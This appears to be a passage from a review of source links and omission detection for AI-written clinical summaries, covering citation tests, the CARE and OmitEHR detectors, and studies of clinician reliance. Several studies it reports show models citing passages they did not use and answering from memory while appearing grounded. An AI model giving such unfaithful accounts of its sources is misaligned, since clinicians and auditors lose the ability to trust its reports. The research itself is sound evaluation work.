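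Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control run without the planted words. They subtracted the control rate from the planted rate:

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{control})$$

For relevant but uncited passages, the attributable rate was 9.1–14.8% on three question sets about Wikipedia text and 2.9% on one about other web pages. Three versions of the model that were trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

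The control does not explain why these rates are so much lower than 57%. Removing the planted words restores the original input, in which the model had not cited the passage, so the control rate here is zero. The control matters for passages that the model already cites for another statement, because a high planted rate for those can be misleading. If the tester counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cites them in 79–90% of planted runs but in every control run, so planting lowered the rate. Counting only citations for the planted statement gives a planted rate of 11–20%.

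Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the original statement did not reappear, about a third of the total. Counting those as cases without a planted citation would reduce 57% to between 36% and 40%. The citation format probably explains more. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to displace the real source, while Command R+ could cite both. The models, questions and planted words also differed, and neither study gives a rate that would apply to a clinical system.

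Khan and Bhuyan point out another way to interpret the test. After the planting, the physiotherapist's entry does contain "stopped apixaban", so a model told to answer from the documents could reasonably cite it. The test shows that matching words can attract a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) gives some support to the original interpretation. It examined a model's internal computations and found that the citation can come from a separate process that runs in parallel with writing the answer.

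### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether a model was answering from memory. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the documents and asked the question again. A model that gives the false date must have used the documents, and one that repeats the original date probably used its memory.

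Six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters gave 1.2–15.7% of their answers from memory. The four larger models still included a citation in 89–100% of these answers. The rate of answers from memory depends on how plausible the false date is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century.

Methods that delete text were poor at detecting the same answers. Leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.54–0.67, and ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues ran on one model, was at chance. They explain that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer, while changing a value makes the model choose between two answers.

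They also tried a program that classifies whether one text follows from another, and it did no better than chance. They argue that such checks cannot detect an answer from memory, because the model cites text that agrees with the answer. But in this experiment the answers from memory contradicted the edited documents, so a good checker should have caught them. The result is at least partly evidence that the program missed changed dates, which is a worrying fault in a tool for checking doses or laboratory values.

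Changing facts in the record would be a good way to test clinical summaries. A model can't get a patient's haemoglobin from its training, but it could produce the usual treatment for an ulcer without using the record. A tester could change "Omeprazole 40 mg daily for eight weeks" to 20 mg for four weeks and check whether the summary changes to match. The tester has to change every copy, including those in headings and medicine lists. When Abbas and colleagues forgot to edit the titles of their documents, the measured rates roughly doubled because the original dates were still available to the models there.

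### Failures that matter to clinicians and auditors

For a family doctor checking the line "Apixaban stopped", it makes little difference whether the model used the highlighted sentence, another copy of it or general knowledge, as long as the sentence supports the line. A highlight is dangerous when it doesn't support the line or leaves out conflicting evidence. For example, a model that searches for supporting sentences after writing the line may cite the day 2 decision to stop apixaban and omit a later entry that restarts it at a lower dose. For a decision like this, the display should show every sentence about the drug, whether or not it influenced the model.

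An auditor wants to know how the system will behave with the next patient. Suppose the model writes "Omeprazole 40 mg daily for eight weeks" because that is the usual course, and the note happens to agree. The summary is correct, so the doctor has no reason to complain, but defaulting to the usual course will produce an error when a patient has an unusual dose. To detect this problem, the auditor has to change the dose in the note and run the summary again.

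## Finding what the summary left out

Ablation tests and source links both start from a line that the model has written, so neither can reveal an omission. The note for the woman with the bleeding ulcer might also include "Penicillin: anaphylaxis in 2019". If the summary leaves this out, every line may still have a correct link, but the doctor has no line about the allergy to click. Two weeks later, a test might find the bacterium that caused her ulcer, and the usual treatment includes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

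Attention weights cannot identify what a summary left out. The weights behind a link come from the queries of the tokens in a summary line, and if the summary omits an allergy, the model has produced no token about it. A groundedness score has the same limit because it is also assigned to a summary line.

### What clinicians find missing

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians tried a summarising tool inside their hospital's record system and commented on 147 summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, such as the 8,192-token capacity of the tool's model, the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Newer models can process far longer records, which should prevent some omissions, but one summary left out that doctors were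 assessing the patient for a kidney transplant even though this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised.

Automated summaries often leave out allergies. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite their own audit of 565 notes from three commercial tools that turn consultations into notes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information.

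In the Dutch evaluation by Mehri and colleagues, 20 of the 292 machine-written narratives scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, nine lacked the management plan and five lacked the medication details. The raters did not have the full record, so they could notice a missing plan but probably not the omission of a particular allergy.

Good source links do not prevent omissions. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarise scanned records from other hospitals and cite the file and page for its information. Surgical staff rated the citations highly in 85% of 62 summaries, but rated thoroughness low in 45%. Some of the missing facts could have changed treatment, such as a genetic variant or a biopsy clip (a marker left in the breast)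 that had moved.

A summary can also include a treatment but leave out the reason for it. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, analysed 64 public Reddit discussions, seven of them about AI documentation or communication. In one, a rehabilitation clinician described a well-written AI discharge note from another hospital. The note listed the drugs the patient had started but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anti-seizure drug. It also did not say whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. As Atiku and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence for missing reasons comes mainly from this one discussion, so it does not show how common the problem is.

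A source link can show the doctor a reason that the summary left out if that reason is in the linked sentence. For example, clicking on "Apixaban stopped" shows the words "after GI bleed", but not a separate entry on when to restart the drug. In another discussion, several clinicians said that links to the original notes were what made an AI summary useful.

Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for a situation where someone has to check an AI's output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. Omissions can easily put a family doctor in this position. The doctor was not at the hospital and can rule out an omission only by reading the whole record, which the summary should make unnecessary.

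### Asking a model what is missing

A heat map of the whole note does not depend on the summary, so it could draw attention to a fact the summary omits. But this works only if the colours reflect clinical importance, and scores learned from diagnosis codes may not reflect it.

Another approach is to give a second language model the source and the summary and ask it to find errors. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of consultation notes that were identical except for an error in one note. The flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. The researchers measured how reliably eight versions of the checking model scored the flawed note below the correct one, with 0.5 as chance. The results were 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 for omissions.

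Fox and colleagues think the models fail because the question "is anything missing?" gives them no text to check. Earlier work they cite offers a related explanation, that an absent fact has no key for attention to match. Physicians may not share this weakness, since reviewing physicians in another study cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

The models did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt that combined both steps detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. Checking each fact separately detected 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%. Both methods failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading.

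### How CARE scores each source sentence

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, start from the source and ask whether each sentence is important enough for the summary and whether the summary already covers it.

In a close examination of 16 hospital records, the summaries did not cover 1,344 of the 1,808 source sentences, but only 279 of those 1,344 were important enough to count as omissions. A display that highlighted every source sentence without a link to the summary would therefore be wrong about four times out of five.

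CARE asks GPT-5-mini each question five times. The importance score is the average of the five answers, with "essential" counted as 1, "relevant" as 0.5 and "not relevant" as 0. The non-coverage score works the same way, from 0 for a fully covered sentence to 1 for a missing one. CARE highlights a sentence if both scores reach their thresholds. In one calibration on hospital records, the thresholds were 0.30 for importance and 0.05 for non-coverage. The scores in this example are invented.

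| Source sentence | Importance | Non-coverage | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin: anaphylaxis in 2019. | 0.9 | 1.0 | yes |
| Haemoglobin 81 at discharge, repeat within 48 hours. | 1.0 | 0.1 | yes |
| Team stopped apixaban on day 2 after GI bleed. | 1.0 | 0.0 | no |
| Lives with her sister. | 0.1 | 1.0 | no |

The haemoglobin sentence has a non-coverage score of 0.1 because one of the five answers was "partly covered". With a threshold of 0.05, a single such answer is enough to highlight an important sentence. This makes CARE cautious, but it also produces many highlights.

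### What CARE guarantees

The thresholds come from a set of documents with known omissions. GPT-5 labels these omissions, using a summary written by a person as a guide to what matters. For any pair of thresholds τ (importance) and γ (non-coverage), the loss for document X is the share of its true omissions that CARE fails to highlight:

$$L_{\tau,\gamma}(X)=1-\frac{|T(X)\cap H_{\tau,\gamma}(X)|}{|T(X)|}$$

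T is the set of true omissions and H is the set of highlighted sentences, so the fraction is the share of omissions that CARE highlights. Missing one of 20 omissions gives a loss of 0.05, while missing the only omission gives a loss of 1. A document without omissions has a loss of 0.

CARE tries 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from permissive to strict. For each pair, it tests statistically whether the average loss is low enough, and it stops at the first pair that fails. From the pairs that passed, it chooses the one with the fewest highlights. If τ* and γ* are the chosen thresholds, the guarantee is

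$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[L_{\tau^*,\gamma^*}(X)]\le\alpha\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Bedi and colleagues set α to 0.15 and δ to 0.05. If many hospitals calibrated CARE this way, at least 95% of them would get a threshold that misses, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions.

The guarantee holds on average across documents similar to those used for calibration, so CARE can still miss a much larger share in a particular note. The guarantee also gives every omission equal weight, so the missed 15% could include the penicillin allergy.

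The two thresholds have to be calibrated together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added a coverage threshold, the average loss on hospital records was 49.8%. A hospital also needs at least 19 labelled documents. With fewer, no pair of thresholds can pass the test, even one that misses nothing, so CARE highlights the entire source.

### How much the doctor has to read

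The table shows CARE's results on four kinds of clinical text, with summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. For the hospital courses, the model received MIMIC discharge notes without the section describing the course of the admission, and had to write that section.

| Source | Sentences in source | Highlighted | Omissions recovered | Documents with a missed omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 8 | 26.4% | 90.4% | 2.6% |
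| Consultations | 52 | 29.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospital courses | 115 | 62.0% | 89.5% | 63.0% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 359 | 65.7% | 90.9% | 93.6% |

For the hospital courses, CARE highlighted about 71 of 115 sentences to recover roughly 90% of the omissions. Highlighting the same number at random would recover about 62%, so the scores help, but a doctor would still have to read most of the note. If the 16 closely examined records are typical, only about 15 of the 71 sentences are true omissions. CARE still missed at least one omission in 63% of the documents.

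In the records of whole hospital stays, about 19% of the highlighted sentences repeated something CARE had already highlighted. Grouping the repeated sentences would shorten the list without losing any information.

The results also depend on who decides what counts as an omission. Two clinicians labelled a small sample of consultations. CARE missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions one clinician labelled, but 21.0% of those the other labelled, which is above the 15% target. A hospital can calibrate CARE on its own clinicians' labels, but it would first have to settle such disagreements.

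### CARE's clinician study

Bedi and colleagues tested an earlier version of CARE with three clinicians, all of whom co-authored the paper. Each clinician reviewed 25 documents and highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary. CARE's highlights were visible in 37 of the 75 reviews. The main measure was assisted coverage, the share of true omissions that either the clinician or CARE had highlighted. It was 50.4% without CARE and 79.0% with it, and a review took about 11 minutes in both cases.

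Assisted coverage counts an omission as found even if the clinician ignored CARE's highlight. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Assisted coverage also rose unevenly, from 20% to 68% for one clinician but only from 70% to 84% for another.

The clinicians then edited the summaries, and GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited versions. Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with and without CARE. The highlights clearly showed the clinicians more omissions, but there is no evidence that they made the final summaries more complete.

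### Learning importance from past summaries

A system can learn what is important from what clinicians have included in the past, instead of asking a language model. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a clinician-written hospital course. GPT-5-mini labelled every sentence in the source notes as directly included in the clinician's text, indirectly related to it or absent from it. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences would be reflected in a clinician's summary.

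For a new admission, OmitEHR ranks all the source sentences and keeps the top 100. A language model checks which of these the generated summary does not cover, and OmitEHR shows those as possible omissions.

Length and repetition are poor guides to which sentences belong in a summary. When Lin and colleagues ranked sentences by length alone, the AUROC for predicting what clinicians had included was 0.59, and ranking by repetition was at chance (0.51). Attention heat maps that favour long or repeated sentences may therefore be unreliable. OmitEHR reached 0.83 and GPT-5-mini 0.81, although GPT-5-mini had also produced the labels, which agreed only moderately with clinicians' own.

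In the more useful test, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 generated summaries, without knowing which system had found them. The comparison system used GPT-5-mini to score importance, much as CARE does, but without CARE's calibrated thresholds.

| Result of the review | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |
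| Confirmed by both clinicians, per summary | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR also cost less, at $0.03–0.13 per summary, and took under 20 seconds. The language model checks at most 100 sentences however long the record is, while a system that scores every sentence gets more expensive as the record grows.

A list of ten with five or six real omissions is much more practical than 71 highlighted sentences. However, the review measured only how many suggestions were right, because nobody searched the full records for omissions that OmitEHR had missed. OmitEHR also has no guarantee like CARE's. Its top 100 contained only about half of the sentences reflected in clinicians' summaries, partly because long records have more than 100 such sentences. The reviewers also saw a short machine-written explanation of each suggestion's context,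 which may have made them more likely to agree.

OmitEHR could also miss details that the summary covers only partly. It shows a sentence only if the summary does not cover it at all, and it treats "indirectly related" sentences as covered. If the summary says "Anaemia after GI bleed", the sentence "Haemoglobin 81 at discharge, repeat within 48 hours" might count as indirectly related, and the doctor would not see that a repeat blood test is due.

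A model that learns from clinicians can also reproduce their omissions. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention pending tests in their summaries, a model trained on those summaries will probably rank pending tests low.

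### When the record is wrong

All these methods treat the record as correct. In the woman's case, a doctor might copy "Continues apixaban 5 mg twice daily" from the admission note into the day 5 entry, although the team stopped the drug on day 2. If the summary includes "Continues apixaban", its link can lead to the day 5 entry, which supports the line and may well have influenced it. The summary is then wrong even though the link is correct, and the entry's recent date makes the outdated sentence more convincing.

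An omission detector may highlight the same copied sentence as missing when the summary correctly says "Apixaban stopped", because the sentence looks important and the summary does not cover it. A doctor who sees both sentences can investigate the conflict, but one who simply adds the highlighted sentence will introduce an error. This is a realistic risk because clinicians often copy earlier notes forward.

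Errors can also come from AI-written text already in the record. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had one model add an unsupported possible diagnosis to a patient's notes and another model write the hospital course from them. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the hospital courses when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. These figures exclude cases where the diagnosis also appeared in the hospital course when it had not been added to the notes. Other models repeated the added diagnosis at rates between 2.5% and 31.2%.

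The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility rather than presenting it as confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality did not change detectably. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

A source link from such a line would lead to the sentence with the added diagnosis, which would agree with the line. To find the error, the doctor would have to look for the symptoms or test results that should support the diagnosis and notice that the record contains none.

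## How clinicians use highlighted evidence

A correct source link helps a patient only if the doctor clicks on it, reads the sentence and notices any mismatch with the summary. User studies have measured whether clinicians like a display, whether it saves them time, whether they catch more errors with it, and whether they rely on the system only when it is right. A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on another. For example, doctors who check less will finish sooner but may miss errors. Doctors who distrust every line will reject all the errors, but also a lot of correct information.

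No one appears to have published a study that gave clinicians attention-derived highlights on summaries. The heat map in *Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization* was only a demonstration, and Yan, Nguyen and colleagues scored ClinTrace's links against a language model's labels. The available studies tested similar displays, such as sentences linked by similarity, lists of references, cited textbook passages and heat maps on X-rays. A doctor can't tell whether attention or some other method selected a highlighted sentence, so findings about how people read highlights may well apply to attention-based ones. The size of an effect may differ, because it depends on how often the links are wrong and how obvious the mistakes are.

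### Usability and trust

In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a display much like the one in the apixaban example. Clicking a summary sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 clinicians, from medical students to senior physicians, tried it on two invented patient charts in half-hour video sessions.

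Participants gave the tool an average score of 86.25, which is high, on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. On a scale of 0 to 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, 22 answered 9 or 10 and six answered 6 or less. One participant said that the links save "a lot of time", but the study did not measure time or whether anyone caught an error. Some of the authors work for Abstractive Health, the company concerned, so an independent test would be valuable.

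A tool can also score high on usability when its links are wrong. The program linked each summary sentence to the one source sentence with the most similar embedding, and classed the match as verified if the cosine similarity was at least 0.70. Clinicians helped choose that cut-off by reviewing matches during development, without formal validation. A source sentence that contradicts the summary sentence could still pass the cut-off. When a summary sentence combined several source sentences, the interface showed only one of them. Participants described a single location as sufficient, but they could not easily tell what the other sentences contained.

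Clinicians also liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or unexpected. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves routine-looking errors unchecked. If the summary gives the usual dose of omeprazole for a patient who takes an unusual one, few doctors would think to click on the line.

Other studies have measured trust. In a randomised trial by Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), 356 clinicians rated their trust in AI treatment recommendations. The share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% when the system split each recommendation into separate claims and linked every claim to a guideline. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) compares ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. Thirty urologists rated UroBot's sources as verifiable 84% of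 the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. But UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% against 50%), so the source display may explain only part of the urologists' preference for UroBot.

More trust in a model is an improvement only when its output is correct. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians considered a model's predictions for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They rated the model as more reliable after viewing information about its quality, yet most could not describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed. A hospital that prints "validated on 500 notes" beside a summary could raise trust in the same way, even if readers don't understand what the validation covered.

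Trust and performance can move in opposite directions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but clinicians gave lower trust ratings when the system showed how much each feature, such as a symptom, contributed to its prediction (4.62) than when it showed a standard clinical score (4.95). The wider literature is also mixed. Of seven medical imaging studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear.

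### Time

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) timed eight physicians as each answered 19 questions about eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had only the electronic record for half of the patients. For the other half, they also had a GPT-4o summary, which ended with a list of the type and date of each source note.

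The physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). Their accuracy was similar, at 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without. Even so, all eight said they were likely or very likely to use such summaries in practice, and seven expected them to save time.

The study had only eight physicians, so it could easily have missed a modest time saving. Practice had a larger effect than the summary. The average time fell from 12.5 minutes for a physician's first case to 8.6 for the last. Physicians who took more of their answers from the summary finished sooner, but they chose how much to use it and may have used it more for patients whose records were easy to summarise. Verma and colleagues suggest that their test underestimates the benefit, because doctors in a real hospital return to the same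 record several times and get interrupted. That may be true, but it would take another timed study to show it.

When the physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it without opening the record. The share was 82.7% for questions such as which heart procedures the patient had had, but only 27.6% for whether there was a reason to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs. Answering "no" to that question means trusting that the summary has left nothing out, and the physicians seem to have understood that a summary is weak evidence that something is absent.

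Some physicians instead stopped using a summary after noticing a small inaccuracy, a form of under-reliance that wastes the correct information. Others complained about scrolling to the bottom of the page for the references and asked for them to appear when the cursor hovers over a line. The study therefore provides little evidence about links that open the exact sentence, which should save more searching.

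### Catching errors

Targeted Oncology (2026) reports an experiment in which oncology specialists, working without highlights, found an average of 47.8% of the errors planted in complex discharge notes, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen or an inconsistent laboratory value. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%, but Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital could run itself, found only 35.6%. A display could help clinicians find many more errors, but there is little evidence that highlights do. CARE's highlights, for example, did not lead clinicians to mark significantly more omissions themselves.

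In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of highlighting better than any of the clinical studies did. They prompted language models to tag the important facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them, and displayed the tags as coloured highlights. They also made copies of the same answers without the tags. The questions were arithmetic and reading problems, and half of the answers were wrong. They randomly assigned 63 students to the highlighted or the plain version and gave them up to two minutes to judge each answer.

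The highlights made the students about 25% faster, with an average of 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They also made the students more likely to accept answers, whether they were right or wrong. With highlights, the students accepted 84.5% of the right answers, compared with 78.8% without them, but rejected only 54.8% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still improve accuracy overall. The table applies the students' rates to 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong.

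| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 709 | 760 |
| Correct answers rejected | 191 | 140 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72 | 55 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 45 |

With highlights, the share of correct judgements rises from 78% to 82%, but the number of accepted errors also rises, from 28 to 45. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. However, overall accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A doctor who wrongly doubts a summary line spends a minute checking the note, while one who wrongly accepts "Apixaban stopped" may leave a patient at risk of a stroke.

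The participants were students working on puzzles, and the model wrote the highlights itself. An arithmetic answer can use all the right facts and still contain a calculation error, so accurate highlights can accompany a wrong answer. In a clinical summary, a highlight can expose an error, such as "severe" where the source has "moderate". Highlights may therefore do less harm there, except in lines where the model draws its own conclusion from accurate facts.

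### Over-reliance and heat maps

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and it can occur without highlighting. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A family doctor whose first fifty source links have all been correct is in a similar position to those radiologists after the first ten mammograms.

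In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect against this by exposing bad reasoning. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

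Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or took away.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, and that recovery was not statistically significant. Yet the maps revealed the bias by marking irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

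Those maps resemble the faithful highlight on the sentence about the sister who stopped apixaban, so the result suggests that doctors may not always act on such a clue. Still, a coloured patch on an X-ray takes much more interpretation than a sentence about the wrong person, so over-reliance may be less severe with text, provided the doctor reads the sentence.

Explanations have helped in other experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on images with and without lesions, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% with predictions alone. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the benefit probably came from fewer false alarms. The explanations may have helped by showing the radiologists where to look for a lesion themselves. A highlighted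 sentence similarly shows a doctor where to look when the task is to check one definite statement.

An explanation can also add very little benefit over a prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made the gain look like an effect of the heat map, when it came almost entirely from the prediction.

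In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) use "attention" to mean heat maps over images, made by five methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. They did not test the attention weights of a language model, though their title seems to rule out attention in general as an explanation. The study asked 180 psychology students to understand a network that identifies birds. The students were divided into nine groups, and one group saw no explanations, five saw heat maps, and three saw other kinds of explanation.

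Their measures are useful for any display. Justified positive trust is the share of the network's correct predictions that a person expects to be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of its wrong predictions that the person expects to be wrong. Someone who trusts every prediction scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. Heat maps did not significantly improve either measure compared with no explanation. Explanations did better when they were based on concepts, such as how much stripes matter for recognising a zebra, or when they showed what change to the image would have changed the answer.

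The students also rated the usefulness of the heat maps at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale up to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations. This is weak evidence about doctors reading sentences, but it suggests that showing which parts of an input a model relied on, without showing how it used them, may not help people predict its mistakes.

### Physicians' answers with cited sources

The most relevant study of reliance, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), used text. The researchers built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. CORA searches for passages, checks whether they contain enough information and, if not, searches again, for up to three rounds in total. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

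The study involved 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, giving 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and chose whether to change their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong. The display resembled a summary line with highlighted evidence, because a model had highlighted the relevant sentences in the passages. That model had no access to CORA's answer.

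Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well the physicians judged CORA's advice. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied every answer without reading the passages would have been more accurate than the assisted physicians were on average.

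Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures of appropriate reliance from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers decisions where the physician was wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong:

$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to the correct advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers with correct advice}}$$

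$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\text{correct first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all correct first answers with wrong advice}}$$

A physician with perfect judgement would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always copies the system gets a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it gets the reverse. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they were neither copying the system blindly nor ignoring its advice. The results changed greatly when Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

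| First answer | CORA's answer | Citation judged supportive | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Wrong | Right | No | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Right | Wrong | No | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong and the physicians saw no support for its answer in the citations, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases.

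The physicians had good reason to treat support as a sign of a correct answer. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where the majority saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But apparent support also made the remaining errors harder to resist. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could have supported a wrong answer, so the physicians must have mistaken a passage on the right topic for one that established the answer.

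### Why the link with citations is an association

The table does not prove that the citations caused physicians to give up correct answers, because the support was not randomly assigned. The physicians rated it themselves, after seeing CORA's answer and just before their final decision. A physician already convinced by the answer might be more inclined to see support in the passages, so the rating could be a result of the change of mind.

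The questions may also have differed. A wrong answer is more likely to look well supported when a question is difficult and two diagnoses have similar textbook descriptions. Physicians are probably less sure of their first answer to such a question, and might have changed it even without citations. The study can't separate these explanations because no group saw CORA's answers without citations.

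Some physicians may have changed their answers because they thought again. The counts imply that six of the 23 newly wrong answers came when CORA had agreed with the physician's correct first answer, so wrong advice cannot explain those six. The numbers are also small. The 95% confidence interval for keeping a correct answer is 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. These intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

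Other evidence makes a causal effect plausible. In the *HoT* experiment, which used random assignment, highlights caused students to accept more wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues also cite a study in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a model's answers.

The result may not apply directly to discharge notes, because the physicians were answering dermatology questions and could compare CORA's advice with an answer from their own knowledge. A family doctor who does not already know whether the hospital stopped apixaban depends on the summary and its link, and so has less reason to doubt a wrong line. But checking whether a sentence says "stopped" takes less judgement than deciding whether a textbook passage settles a diagnosis. Over-reliance on a misleading link could therefore be more or less common than in the CORA study.

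Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the causes. It would pair correct and incorrect advice with supporting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, contradicting evidence or no evidence. For a discharge note, the researchers could show doctors "Apixaban stopped" in cases where it is true and in cases where it is false. Some doctors would see no link, and others would see a link to the decision on day 2, to the sentence about the sister or to "Continues apixaban 5 mg twice daily". If doctors accepted the false line more often with a link to the sentence about the sister than with no link, the link itself would be causing over-reliance. If they accepted it less often, they would be using the sentence to catch the error.

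## Choosing the display and auditing it in use

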